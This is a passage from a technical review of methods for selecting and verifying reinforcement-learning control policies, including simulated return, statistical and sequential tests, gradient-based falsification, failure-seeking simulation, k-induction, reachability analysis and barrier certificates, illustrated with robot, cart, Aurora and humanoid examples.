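where s is the standard deviation of the returns. For a success rate p, this becomes √(p(1 − p)/n). With a true rate of 97% and 100 episodes, this comes to 1.7 percentage points, so the measured score will usually lie somewhere between 94% and 100%.

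The difference between two policies' estimated success rates includes the sampling error of both estimates. If each policy runs for 100 episodes, one with a true success rate of 97% will score higher than one with a true rate of 98% about one time in four. An engineer needs about 3,800 episodes per policy for an 80% chance of detecting this difference at the usual 5% significance level. 100 episodes per policy are too few to reliably rank policies whose true success rates all lie between 96% and 100%.

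Running all the candidates in the same scenes helps, because scenes that are hard for every policy lower all the scores alike. In the best case, the 97% policy fails in every scene where the 98% policy fails, and about 800 episodes are enough.

Rare disasters cause a different kind of error. The true expected return fully accounts for them, but the measured average leaves them out until one happens. *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (Uesato, Kumar et al., 2018) gives the example of a car company for which one accident outweighs the benefit of 100 million faultless miles. A car that crashes once every 50 million miles would then do more harm than good, yet it would have a 98% chance of completing a one-million-mile test drive without a crash.

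### How little a clean record proves

A policy with failure rate p completes n episodes without a failure with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. This probability drops to 5% when p is about 3/n, so n episodes without a failure rule out higher failure rates with 95% confidence. For example, 100 such episodes rule out only rates above about 3%. Showing with the same confidence that a policy's failure rate is at most 1 in 100,000 takes about 300,000 episodes without a failure.

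A simulator can sometimes run enough trials to show that failures are rare, but a robot can't. *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?* (Snyder, Hancock et al., 2025) reports that researchers typically run 10 to 60 trials per setting on real hardware, because somebody has to reset the scene each time. Even 60 trials without a failure rule out only failure rates above 5%, at 95% confidence.

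### Why the winner's score is too high

If 50 policies each succeed in exactly 97% of episodes, each has a 4.8% chance of completing 100 episodes without a failure, and there is a 91% chance that at least one of them does. An engineer who chose that policy would expect a 100% success rate, but its true rate would still be 97%. In a pool of 780 such policies, about 37 would have perfect scores.

When policies' scores are noisy, the highest score is too high on average because good luck helps a policy come first. This bias grows with the number of policies and the noise in each score. Testing the winner again on fresh episodes and reporting only the new score removes the bias, but it doesn't make the winner a better policy than the others.

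Verification avoids this problem because a sound verifier never certifies a policy that violates the property, whether it checks one candidate or 780. A larger pool only gives more policies a chance to pass.

### What return does better

Return reflects how often situations occur, so a policy that hits every chair leg scores poorly in a simulator full of chairs. A SAT or UNSAT result does not reflect frequency, so a very rare combination of sensor readings counts as much as a common one. Weighting violations by the states a policy visits only partly corrects this.

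Simulation also covers whole episodes, so it can reveal failures that a check on single decisions cannot. Marzari and colleagues point out that a policy can be robust at every step and still reach an unsafe state, because small errors build up over a long run.

Network size matters much less in simulation than in verification. Simulation only requires computing the policy's output for one input at a time, so it can also test the policies that are hardest to verify, such as those that use camera images or depend on earlier observations.

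Selection by simulated return doesn't require anyone to list the faults in advance. If a robot hesitates in doorways, it reaches fewer targets in time and its return drops, even if no engineer thought to check for this. But the reward function has to be right. Manganaris and colleagues mention reward hacking, in which a policy earns reward in ways its designers did not intend, as one source of unsafe behaviour. Verifying a separately written property can expose this fault, but ranking policies by the reward that trained them can't, and may even put the policy that does it most first.

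A verifier's main advantage is that it covers inputs the simulator never produces. When it checks a single decision, its result also doesn't depend on whether the simulator models friction or motor delays correctly. In the robot study, 778 of 780 policies with high success rates violated at least one property, so a high success rate is weak evidence that a policy has no such faults.

### Searching for violations with gradients

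Several methods that search for failures fall between simulation and proof. Manganaris and colleagues call such a search falsification and class it as weaker than verification, because finding no failures does not prove that none exist.

A gradient attack is the simplest such search for a written property. It works like the gradient search for disagreement between two policies, but each step raises the score of the unwanted action instead of the distance between their outputs.

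Amir and colleagues ran a common version, the basic iterative method, on all 780 policies and all three collision properties. Each attack started at the centre of the input ranges and took 40 steps of 0.01. The attacks used the same slack margins as the verifier, and found 1,421 of its 2,126 violations. The last column of the table shows how often a policy had the fault although the attack had found nothing:

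| Algorithm | Violations found by the verifier | Found by the attack | Faulty policies among empty searches |
|---|---|---|---|
| DDQN | 765 | 405 | 360 of 375 |
| Reinforce | 761 | 671 | 90 of 109 |
| PPO | 600 | 345 | 255 of 435 |
| All | 2,126 | 1,421 | 705 of 919 |

Counting a search that found no violation as a pass would have been wrong 77% of the time. The attack would also make DDQN look much safer than Reinforce, because it found violations in 52% of the DDQN searches and 86% of the Reinforce searches. The verifier, however, found violations in 98% of the queries for both algorithms.

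A stronger attack might narrow this gap considerably. The attack took forty steps of 0.01, so it could move an input by at most 0.4. The direction of the target ranges from 0 to 1 and started at 0.5, so the attack could not reach values below 0.1 or above 0.9. It also used only one starting point, although the networks were small enough to allow thousands. SuperSimple's gradient search did better on the aircraft collision-avoidance networks, where it found about four fifths of the known violations.

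Amir and colleagues also consider gradient attacks unsuitable for the loop properties, because the inputs at successive steps depend on one another. This seems to be a limit of the usual attacks rather than of gradients in general. The alternating loop has only ten free numbers, so a search could vary those and calculate the remaining inputs from them.

### Steering the simulator towards failures

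A gradient attack needs a written property and usually tests one decision. Uesato and colleagues, then at DeepMind, searched instead for starting situations from which a whole episode ends in failure. In one of their two simulated tasks, a car had to follow a track without hitting a wall, and the starting situation was the track's shape. In the other, a humanoid had to stay on its feet, and the starting situation was its initial standing pose.

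The final humanoid agents failed rarely enough that random testing could hardly find a failure. After fewer than 300,000 episodes of training, the median agent fell once in 110,000 episodes. Even a random test as long as the whole training run would have had about a 6% chance of producing no falls.

The researchers got around this by learning from weaker agents:

1. During training, they recorded each starting situation, how far training had progressed and whether the agent failed. Early versions fail often, so this gives many examples of failure at no extra cost.
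2. They trained a second network to predict the probability of failure from a starting situation.
3. To test the final agent, they drew many random situations, ran only the one with the highest predicted probability of failure, and repeated this until the agent failed.

The table shows the expected number of episodes before the first failure, for the median of five agents:

| Task | Random testing | Guided search | Median speedup |
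|---|---|---|---|
| Driving | 1,000 | 5 | 198 times |
| Humanoid | 110,000 | 33 | 3,100 times |

The gain in computing time was smaller because training the predictor also takes time. For the humanoid, random testing would have taken 77 hours, compared with 70 minutes to train the predictor and 6 minutes to search.

The same predictor can help estimate how often an agent fails. If the engineer tests hard scenes more often than they occur, each failure must count for proportionally less. Suppose 1% of all scenes are hard, and an agent fails in 1% of those and never in others. In 1,000 episodes with only hard scenes, it will fail about ten times. Multiplying this 1% failure rate by the 1% share of hard scenes gives the overall rate, 1 in 10,000. Random testing would need about 100,000 episodes to see as many failures.

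This correction, called importance sampling, gives the right answer on average as long as every scene that can cause a failure has some chance of being selected. If the predictor rates a dangerous type of scene as almost harmless, the test will rarely include it and the estimate will usually be too low. For the humanoid, Uesato and colleagues needed 15,000 episodes to estimate the failure rate to within a factor of three with 95% confidence, while random testing needed 510,000.

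They then applied the method to a pool of 50 humanoid agents saved at regular points in training, excluding the earliest ones. After the random tests, 36 of the 50 had never failed, so an engineer would have had no basis for choosing among them. The guided tests quickly exposed the weak agents and led to a choice that was more than three times as reliable. This is good evidence that how agents are tested affects the quality of the chosen policy, although it comes from one task and the failures occurred only in simulation.

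The method assumes that weak agents fail in similar ways to strong ones. If the final agent has a new kind of fault, the predictor may steer the tests away from it. Uesato and colleagues also tried rerunning the situations where the agent had failed during training. This reduced the number of episodes needed to find a failure to about 10,000 for the median humanoid agent, but it found no failures for one agent.

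An engineer with a pool of candidates has another source of hard scenes, because any scene in which one candidate fails can be used to test the others. Separate training runs may produce different weaknesses, so the failures collected from the whole pool should cover more faults than those from a single run.

### A statistical limit on failures

Some tasks need a stated limit on how often whole episodes fail. Statistical model checking provides one by running the policy in randomly drawn scenarios until the results support a conclusion. Its simplest form applies the Wilks formula for random inputs to whole scenarios. After 459 scenarios without a violation, the engineer can say with 99% confidence that the policy fails in at most 1% of scenarios drawn the same way.

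*Safe and Robust Neural Policy Learning with Statistical Verification* (Curcio, Cao and Caccamo, 2026) describes Curr-ES, a method that tests a policy as part of training. Curr-ES tries random changes to the policy's weights and moves towards those that do well. It then tests the policy on new scenarios and adds any that the policy fails to the training set. Once the policy passes, Curr-ES enlarges the region of starting states and repeats the process.

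They applied the same test to policies from four versions of SAC, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm. All four had reached comparable returns on both tasks, balancing a pole on a cart and flying a quadrotor to a target. The table shows how often they broke the safety limits from the smaller region of starting states, along with the lowest return observed:

| Training method | Cart: violations | Cart: lowest return | Quadrotor: violations | Quadrotor: lowest return |
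|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAC | 13.66% | 7.62 | 8.58% | 285.01 |
| SAC, reward for approaching a stable state | 2.57% | 11.47 | 5.26% | 14.86 |
| SAC, adjustable penalty for violations | 2.55% | 10.21 | 47.62% | 128.05 |
| SAC, correcting a conventional controller | 4.97% | 11.26 | 14.60% | 36.04 |
| Curr-ES | none found | 452.55 | none found | 447.90 |

On the quadrotor, policies with comparable training returns differed ninefold in how often they broke the limits. In the enlarged region, violation rates reached 54%. The comparison with Curr-ES is less fair, because Curr-ES trained directly on the scenarios in which it had failed and used far more computing power. It took 2.5 hours on 1,000 processor cores for the cart and 14.3 hours for the quadrotor, while the SAC policies took about 4 and 10 hours on a single core.

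Passing a statistical test gives a much weaker guarantee than a proof. A robot that runs 100 episodes a day could fail once a day and still meet a 1% limit. Showing that the failure rate is below 1 in 100,000 would take about 460,000 scenarios without a failure. The result also holds only for the distribution the scenarios came from, including its assumptions about sensor noise and disturbances.

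Testing a whole pool makes luck a problem again. At 99% confidence, a policy that fails slightly more than 1% of the time has almost a 1% chance of passing. If all 780 candidates were like that, about eight would pass. To keep the chance of any false pass in the pool below 1%, the engineer can divide the permitted error by 780, which raises the number of clean scenarios each policy needs from 459 to 1,121. The same applies when a policy fails, trains further and retakes the test, since each attempt is another chance to pass by luck.

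Curcio and colleagues suggest measuring a policy's quality by the size of the region where it passes verification. To support this, they compared policies from the first and last stages of training. The ordinary Curr-ES policy from the first stage failed to balance the pole on the real cart, and the first-stage quadrotor policies failed in a more detailed simulator. The later policies did better, but they had also trained for longer, so the size of the region may not be the reason. It could still be a useful score for ranking candidates.

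Results on the real cart also showed the limits of ranking by simulated return. Curr-ES and a version trained with noise had both passed the test, and Curr-ES had a slightly higher worst-case return in simulation (452.55, compared with 445.61). But on the hardware without added disturbances, Curr-ES took 14 to 19 seconds to settle, while the version trained with noise took 1 to 2.

### Comparing two finalists

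When several policies pass every check, average performance is again a sensible way to choose among them. The usual statistical test requires the engineer to fix the number of episodes in advance. Adding episodes and testing again after an unclear result increases the risk of finding a "significant" difference by chance. Five evenly spaced tests, each at the 5% level, raise that risk to about 14%.

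Sequential tests remain valid when results are checked repeatedly as trials accumulate. Snyder and colleagues (2025) introduced STEP, a sequential test for results that are either success or failure. It stops as soon as the evidence is strong enough, and makes no decision if two policies are too close to tell apart within the planned number of trials. *Beyond Binary Success* (Snyder, Badithela and colleagues, 2026) extended the idea to any score with fixed limits, such as a return scaled to lie between 0 and 1.

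Their test, N-SCORE, keeps a running total X that starts at 1. After each pair of episodes, one with policy A and one with policy B, it multiplies X by

1 + ξ(r_B − r_A)

where r_A and r_B are the two scores and ξ is a number between 0 and 1, chosen before the episodes. X works like the money of a gambler who bets on B. If B is no better than A, the bet is fair or worse, and a gambler who starts with 1 has at most a one-in-twenty chance of ever reaching 20. When X does reach 20, the engineer can therefore conclude that B is better, with at most a 5% risk of error however often they looked.

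With ξ = 0.5, each episode pair in which only B succeeds multiplies X by 1.5, and eight such pairs are enough if A never succeeds alone. When the success rates are close, such as 97% and 98%, even the best fixed ξ would need roughly 2,900 episodes per policy.

In simulation, N-SCORE needed 8 episodes per policy to distinguish PPO from another algorithm, DDPG, on a task that involves moving a two-legged runner, and 267 on a pendulum-balancing task. It could not distinguish SAC from TD3 on the pendulum task even with 1,000 episodes, because both earned the maximum return in every episode.

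More detailed scores can greatly reduce the number of runs needed. On five simulated manipulation tasks, a fixed test would have taken 2,000 runs. STEP took 1,280 using only success or failure, and N-SCORE took 598 using partial credit for completed subtasks. For a wheeled robot, partial credit could be the share of the distance covered.

With more than two finalists, the permitted error has to cover all the comparisons. Dividing the 5% among the 1,225 pairs of 50 policies raises the threshold for X from 20 to 24,500. Because X grows by multiplication, each comparison needs only about three to four times as many episodes. All these tests also assume that episodes are independent and conditions stay the same, which may not hold if the battery runs down or somebody moves the furniture between trials. They compare averages, so a policy can win while crashing more often than its rival.

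### The methods side by side

| Method | Needs | Can detect | Can establish | Typical cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated return | simulator, reward function | poor average performance, common faults | average return, with a margin of error | thousands of episodes per policy if candidates are close |
| Gradient attack | written property, network weights | many violations of the property | that a violation exists | well under a second for a small network |
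| Failure-seeking simulation | adjustable simulator, data from weaker policies | rare failures over whole episodes | that a failure exists, and roughly how often | tens of episodes to find one, thousands to estimate the rate |
| Statistical verification | simulator, safety limits, distribution of scenarios | failures more frequent than a chosen limit | a limit on the failure rate, at a chosen confidence | 459 clean episodes for 1% at 99% confidence |
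| Sequential comparison | score with fixed limits, independent episodes | differences in average performance | which policy is better on average, at a chosen confidence | fewer than ten to thousands of episodes |
| Formal verification | written property, fairly small network | any violation in the region, however rare | that the region contains no violation | seconds for one decision, hours for twelve |

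The methods miss different faults, so it makes sense to combine them. A reasonable order starts with cheap tests that can only remove bad policies:

1. Run each candidate for about 100 episodes and drop those that clearly fail at the task. Small differences in return don't matter yet.
2. Run gradient attacks from many starting points on every mandatory property, and discard each policy with a confirmed violation.
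3. Use the verifier on the rest.
4. Search for failures over whole episodes, starting with the scenes in which other candidates failed.
5. Compare the remaining policies with a sequential test, in simulation and then, if possible, on the real machine.
6. Test the winner on fresh episodes to get an unbiased return and a limit on its failure rate.

Return comes late in this order because it is most reliable when few candidates are left. The engineer can then run thousands of episodes for each, so luck has less influence on which one is chosen. For a policy that works from camera images, the verifier may be unable to help, and the engineer then has to rely mostly on steps 4 to 6.

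### The comparison that nobody has made

As of October 2026, nobody appears to have chosen one policy by return and another by verification from the same pool, then compared the two in real-world operation. Amir and colleagues did not include this comparison in their robot tests, and Curcio and colleagues ran only policies with a statistical or mathematical guarantee on their hardware. The selection among 50 humanoids comes closest, but it compared two ways of testing in a simulator and used no formal verifier.

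If the policy with the highest return collided in 1% of episodes and the verified one in 0.1%, such a study would need roughly 1,050 episodes with each policy to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, far more than the 10 to 60 that are usual on hardware. Setting up scenes from the verifier's counterexamples would reduce the number but would also favour the verified policy.

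## From checks on single decisions to behaviour over time

Most queries that researchers have used to choose among policies concern a single decision. But a robot makes thousands of decisions in a row, and each one changes what it observes next. A check on one decision can therefore reject a good policy because of an input the robot never encounters, or pass a policy whose decisions each look acceptable but together lead to a crash.

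### Rejected for an impossible input

Pensieve, one of the networked systems that Eliyahu and colleagues verified, chooses the resolution for the next piece of a video. Its inputs include the download times and speeds of the last eight pieces. Suppose each piece was 2 megabits and took 10 seconds to download, so the speed was 0.2 megabits per second. If the engineer sets separate ranges for the times and speeds, the query also covers 10-second downloads at 5 megabits per second, which is impossible for pieces of this size. A policy might well choose high resolution for such an input because the speed is high. If it does, and the property forbids high resolution after slow downloads, the verifier returns SAT and a strict filter discards the policy.

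In *Towards Scalable Verification of Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Amir and colleagues avoided this by calculating each speed from the size and the time. Most verifiers accept only linear constraints, and dividing by the time isn't linear, which is probably why the team fixed the download time in each query and tried values from 4 to 15 seconds in steps of 0.1. They proved in about 20 minutes that Pensieve does not choose the highest resolution under these conditions when little video is left in the buffer. The earlier study had found neither a proof nor a counterexample.

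Often the engineer can't describe exactly which observations can follow each other. Eliyahu and colleagues then allow too many transitions rather than too few. An UNSAT answer remains valid, but a counterexample may contain a transition that can't happen. The engineer can try to reproduce the counterexample in the simulator. If the transition is impossible, the engineer should add the missing constraint and run the query again, because there may also be real violations.

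Some counterexamples that look like rare exceptions are typical of the policy's behaviour. Eliyahu and colleagues found inputs for which DeepRM, a job scheduler, tries to start a job even when the computing cluster has no free resources. Amir and colleagues later proved that whenever the queue contains only identical jobs, DeepRM prefers starting the second job to waiting, however busy the cluster is.

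### Passed despite a crash

The opposite mistake can occur with a cart that drives towards a wall. At every step, the policy either accelerates or brakes, which changes the speed by 0.1 metres per step, and the cart then moves at its new speed. The property requires the policy to brake whenever the wall is 0.5 m away or closer. A hasty candidate accelerates at any greater distance and brakes from 0.5 m on, so it passes. If it starts from rest 1.5 m from the wall, this happens:

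| Step | Action | Speed | Distance left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | accelerate | 0.1 | 1.4 m |
| 2 | accelerate | 0.2 | 1.2 m |
| 3 | accelerate | 0.3 | 0.9 m |
| 4 | accelerate | 0.4 | 0.5 m |
| 5 | brake | 0.3 | 0.2 m |
| 6 | brake | 0.2 | 0 m |

The cart hits the wall although the policy never violated the property. After step 4, the cart needed 0.6 m to stop and had only 0.5 m. The policy made the decisive mistake when it accelerated at 0.9 m, where the property doesn't apply.

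### k-induction

An engineer can use k-induction to prove that a policy stays safe for any number of steps while examining only a few at a time. The proof has two parts:

- **Base case:** from every permitted starting state, the first k states are safe.
- **Induction step:** no sequence of k safe states, wherever it begins, leads to an unsafe next state.

If both hold, the first k states are safe, so the next one is safe too, and the same argument applies to every later state.

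One cautious candidate for the cart accelerates only from a standstill, and only if the wall is more than 0.15 m away. It starts at rest, so its speed never exceeds 0.1 and it never crashes. If the query allows speeds up to 0.5, the verifier with k = 1 finds a safe state that leads to a crash, in which the cart is 0.1 m from the wall and moving at 0.5. This candidate never gets that fast, but the query doesn't exclude the state. With k = 4, the verifier still finds a sequence, with speeds of 0.5, 0.4, 0.3 and 0.2 before the crash. With k = 5, the sequence would have to start at 0.6, which is above the limit, so the answer is UNSAT. A larger k removes impossible counterexamples because each counterexample needs a longer history.

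Amir and colleagues built this method into whiRL 2.0, the successor to Eliyahu and colleagues' tool. It alternates between searching for a real violation within k steps of a starting state and trying to prove the induction step. It raises k until it finds a violation, proves the induction step or runs out of time.

They used a similar argument to prove two properties of Aurora, the Internet congestion controller, for runs of unlimited length. If Aurora must raise its sending rate at least once in any k consecutive decisions, wherever they begin, then it will keep doing so however long it runs. For excellent network conditions (low, steady delays and no losses), they proved this with k = 2 in a few seconds. For poor conditions, in which Aurora has been sending at least twice as much data as arrives, they proved that it lowers its rate at least once in every five decisions. This second proof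 took about 4.5 hours.

Checking single decisions makes the same controller look worse. Eliyahu and colleagues had found excellent conditions in which Aurora lowers its rate. An engineer who required that a controller never do this would have discarded Aurora, even though it can't go two decisions in a row without raising its rate in such conditions.

The proofs need no model of the Internet because they require only that each observation contain the previous one shifted by one step, as in the robot's sliding-window queries, and that new measurements stay within the stated ranges.

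An engineer could rank candidates by the smallest k for which the proof succeeds, since a policy that reacts within two decisions is usually preferable to one that may take five. But the computation required rises steeply with k. Aurora has 48 hidden nodes, so by Eliyahu and colleagues' worst-case estimate, the number of combinations grows from 2⁴⁸ for one decision to 2²⁴⁰ for five.

Amir and colleagues also used whiRL 2.0 with binary search to find limits, such as the largest amount by which Aurora might wrongly lower its rate in excellent conditions. Such a limit would be a useful score for comparing the controllers in a pool. They also trained several Aurora controllers to similar rewards and searched for poor conditions in which each failed to lower its rate. Some failed only when the worst recent ratio of data sent to data received was at least twice the best. For others, failure depended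 on the size of the ratios. The researchers took this as evidence that policies with equal rewards can generalize very differently, but they didn't use it to choose a policy.

### Following the set of reachable states

Another approach starts with the set of all possible starting states and calculates the set of states the system could reach after one step, two steps and so on. If none of these sets contains an unsafe state, the policy is safe over the steps calculated. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026) describes how to do this by applying the bound calculations behind α,β-CROWN to the policy and the equations of motion together.

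The difficulty is that each set is an over-approximation, and the next step starts from the enlarged set. Suppose a robot drives along a corridor with walls 2 m to either side of the centre line. It starts at most 1 m off centre, and at each step the policy moves it halfway back:

x′ = x + u, with u = −0.5x

The robot's real distance from the centre halves at every step, but an analysis that calculates the ranges of x and u separately would not show this. If x lies between −1 and 1, u lies between −0.5 and 0.5, so adding the two ranges gives −1.5 to 1.5. This range is too wide because the calculation ignores that u always points back towards the centre.

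| Step | Real largest distance | Calculated limit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 m | 1 m |
| 1 | 0.5 m | 1.5 m |
| 2 | 0.25 m | 2.25 m |
| 5 | 0.03 m | 7.6 m |
| 10 | 0.001 m | 57.7 m |

At step 2, the calculated range already includes both walls, so the check cannot verify even a good candidate. Dividing the starting range into smaller pieces only delays the problem, because each piece grows about 3,300-fold over 20 steps. Real tools are less crude, but Marzari and colleagues note that their results also become more conservative as the time horizon grows.

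A better method keeps track of how each state depends on the starting state. In the corridor, x₁ = 0.5x₀ and x₂ = 0.25x₀, which give the exact range of each state directly. *The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems* (2026) calls the step-by-step method concrete reachability and the method that handles several steps together symbolic reachability. Symbolic reachability gives tighter ranges, but each problem is larger.

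CLIPPER, one of the newest tools, is designed to make joint analysis fast enough for larger networks. In *Closing the Loop*, Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026) put the policy and the equations of motion for all steps into a single calculation. If the bounds are too loose, CLIPPER can split a hidden node into its active and inactive cases, or divide the range of a state to enclose the nonlinear equations of motion more tightly. The researchers report significant improvements over earlier tools, but also write that existing solvers can't yet handle the network sizes and nonlinear motion of realistic autonomous systems.

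To compare the policies in a pool, the engineer could count how many steps the tool can prove safe for each one, or measure how close the calculated sets come to an unsafe state. As with undecided queries, a poor score may only mean that a policy is hard to analyse.

*Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* (2026) presents ReachECO, which repairs a controller by turning failed multi-step analyses into constraints on what the controller may do. ReachECO works on controllers that divide the input space into regions and take one fixed action in each, so the verifier does not have to bound a neural network's nodes. An exhaustive version is guaranteed to find a repair if one exists for the model of the environment. That model is an over-approximation, so some repairs may correct faults that could never occur.

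### Barrier and Lyapunov certificates

A certificate avoids the growing sets by assigning a number to each state. A barrier certificate B proves safety if it meets three conditions:

1. B is above 0 in every starting state.
2. B is 0 or less in every unsafe state.
3. If B is above 0 now, it is still above 0 after the policy's next action.

For the cart, the distance it would have left after braking to a stop is a suitable choice. With d for the distance to the wall and v for the speed, this is

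B = d − 5v² + 0.5v

Braking leaves B unchanged, and accelerating lowers it by 2v + 0.1. A policy is therefore safe for any number of steps if, in states where B is above 0, it accelerates only when B is greater than 2v + 0.1. The hasty candidate fails this condition because it accelerates at a distance of 0.9 m and a speed of 0.3, where B is 0.6 and would have to be above 0.7. The cautious one passes because it accelerates only when v = 0 and B is above 0.15, and at that speed B only has to be above 0.1.

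The certificate reduces a question about unlimited time to a property of a single decision. Once the engineer has found a suitable B, an ordinary verifier can check every candidate in the pool against it. An UNSAT answer proves that a candidate never crashes, provided that the cart moves as the equations predict. A SAT answer doesn't prove that the candidate is unsafe, because it may never reach the state the verifier found, or it may be safe for a reason that this B doesn't capture.

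A Lyapunov certificate can prove that the system settles at its target. It is a function that is 0 at the target, positive elsewhere, and lower after every step. Controllers that take different routes to the target may each need their own function. The engineer could then rank the controllers by the size of the region where each one's proof holds.

For complicated systems, people may not be able to write down a certificate, so researchers train a second neural network to serve as one. For each policy, a verifier then has to confirm that this network meets the certificate conditions throughout the region. Marzari and colleagues conclude that certificates shift the work of verification but don't remove it.

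### Policies that choose at random

Bacci and Parker (2022), in *Verified Probabilistic Policies for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, verify policies that still choose their actions at random after training, which the robot study had treated as deterministic. They calculate an upper limit on the probability of reaching a failure state within k steps. For an exact state s that isn't a failure, this probability is

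p(s, k) = sum over all next states s′ of P(s, s′) · p(s′, k − 1)

Here P(s, s′) is the probability of moving from s to s′. The value of p is 1 for a failure state, and 0 for any other state when no steps remain.

There are infinitely many states, so Bacci and Parker group similar ones and calculate a range for the probability of each action within a group. Suppose a robot stays close to an obstacle for ten steps, and at each step the policy steers it into the obstacle with a probability between 1% and 3%. Using the upper value at every step gives a crash probability of at most 1 − 0.97¹⁰, or about 26%. If the true probability were 1% at each step, the crash probability would be below 10%. When a group's ranges are too wide, the method splits the group into smaller ones in which the policy behaves more uniformly.

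An engineer can require, for example, that the upper limit on risk stay below 1% for every starting state. Ranking candidates by their upper limits is less reliable. The method gives no lower limit on the real risk, so a policy with an upper limit of 26% could be safer than one with an upper limit of 15%. The analysis also assumes that the robot perceives its state exactly and that each action has one known result.

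### A choice made before the neural policy exists

In *Scalable Synthesis of Verified Controllers in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Xiong and Jagannathan (2021) use a lower bound on the probability of staying safe to choose among simple linear controllers. They make this choice before training a neural policy, so they do not use the bound to choose from a pool of neural policies.

They first generate a family of ten linear controllers by standard methods from control theory, varying the assumed costs and dynamics to make them different. The program then looks for a schedule that assigns one of these controllers to each block of 100 steps. For each step t, it calculates a lower bound p̂ₜ on the probability that the state is safe, and it picks the schedule with the highest sum:

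L = p̂₁ + p̂₂ + … + p̂_M

If L equals the number of steps M, the schedule is safe for the whole run. With ten controllers and ten blocks, there are ten billion schedules, but the program usually checks fewer than 2,000. It drops a schedule when the schedule's sum can no longer beat the best sum so far, or when another schedule keeps the system within a smaller set of states. If the set of possible states shrinks to fit inside an earlier set, the program can stop, because repeating the same controller will keep the system there.

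The chosen schedule then shields a neural policy both while PPO trains it and after deployment. The neural policy itself is not proven safe. On the 23 tasks with reported rewards, training with the shield caused no safety violations, and the shielded policy outperformed ordinary PPO on 19. The method scaled to a helicopter model with 896 state variables, which took about 49 minutes on average. The method needs linear equations of motion, for which reachable sets are much easier to calculate than for a neural policy.

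A sum below M can be used to rank schedules, but it gives little assurance about a whole run. For a pendulum with strong disturbances, the average bound was 0.97 per step. Over 500 steps, the remaining 0.03 per step adds up to 15, which is uninformative as a limit on the probability of failure because it is above 1.

One of the study's smaller experiments comes closer to checking a pool of controllers. The researchers derived 50 linear controllers from a neural policy trained only to keep a pendulum safe, and an existing verification tool proved 35 of them safe. They derived another 50 from a policy that was also rewarded for keeping the pendulum moving, and the tool proved none of them safe. Even on a simple task, performance goals can greatly reduce the number of candidates that a verifier can prove safe.

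### What a closed-loop proof assumes

These methods prove statements about a mathematical system, and the engineer has to make sure that the real one fits it. Akinwande and colleagues, for example, calculate the next state as

next x = x + (F(x) + B·u(x) + e) · δ

F describes how the system moves by itself, u is the policy's output, the matrix B (not the barrier function above) describes the effect of that output, and δ is the length of a step. The disturbance e can take any value within fixed limits. If a real disturbance exceeds those limits, the proof no longer applies. On a wet floor, the cart's speed might drop by only 0.05 with each braking step. It would then need 1.4 m instead of 0.6 m to stop from a speed of 0.4.

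Wider limits cover more real conditions, but fewer candidates can be proved safe within them. Xiong and Jagannathan could prove the pendulum safe with disturbances up to 0.015, but not up to 0.0175. The engineer should therefore use the same limits for every candidate and base them on measurements of the real machine.

The check also needs a limit on sensor error. If the cart's distance reading can be up to 5 cm too high, the policy may accelerate only when the measured B is above 2v + 0.15. The cautious candidate still passes, because it never accelerates at 0.15 m or less. With an error of 6 cm, it would fail, and the cart could actually hit the wall. *Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (Lin, Pinto and Bansal, 2025) addresses controllers that have only an uncertain estimate of their state.

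Any change to the network after verification, such as compression, also voids the proof, because small differences in its actions can add up over many steps. If the engineer can prove a bound on the difference between the new and old outputs, they can include it in the disturbance limits and run the proof again.

A proof over discrete time steps covers only the moments when the controller acts, so a fast vehicle could clip the corner of an obstacle between two safe positions. Marzari and colleagues treat the choice of assumptions as an open problem because researchers haven't settled whether a guarantee should cover the policy alone, the closed loop or a whole set of possible environments.

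### Policies with memory and teams of agents

For a policy with a memory, impossible inputs include memories that no real history could produce. For example, if a robot has had a wall on its left for the last ten steps, its memory could not be that of an open field.

According to Marzari and colleagues, researchers have tried dividing the memory into a finite number of states, or following the reachable states with a known model of the environment. Dividing each of 32 memory values into only two ranges gives 4.3 billion combinations. Even if a program could tell exactly which memory states are feasible, finding all the unsafe ones would be at least as hard as counting the violations of an ordinary policy. Research on such systems continues, for example in *Forward and Backward Reachability Analysis of Closed-loop Recurrent Neural Networks* (2026).

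For a cooperative team, Marzari and colleagues count a violation if at least one agent can act unsafely given its own observation and memory, so the engineer can verify the agents separately and in parallel. The survey leaves open when this is enough to make the team safe. Suppose two robots meet head-on in a corridor, and the rule is that each must turn away from an obstacle ahead. If one turns left and the other right, both obey the rule but move to the same side of the corridor and still block each other.

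Choosing policies for a team may therefore mean verifying combinations. If two robots can each use any of 50 candidates, there are 1,275 different pairings, including those in which both use the same policy. If both must use the same policy, there are only 50. Each check has to cover two networks and both robots' movements, so it makes sense to reduce the pool first by checking candidates against single-agent properties.
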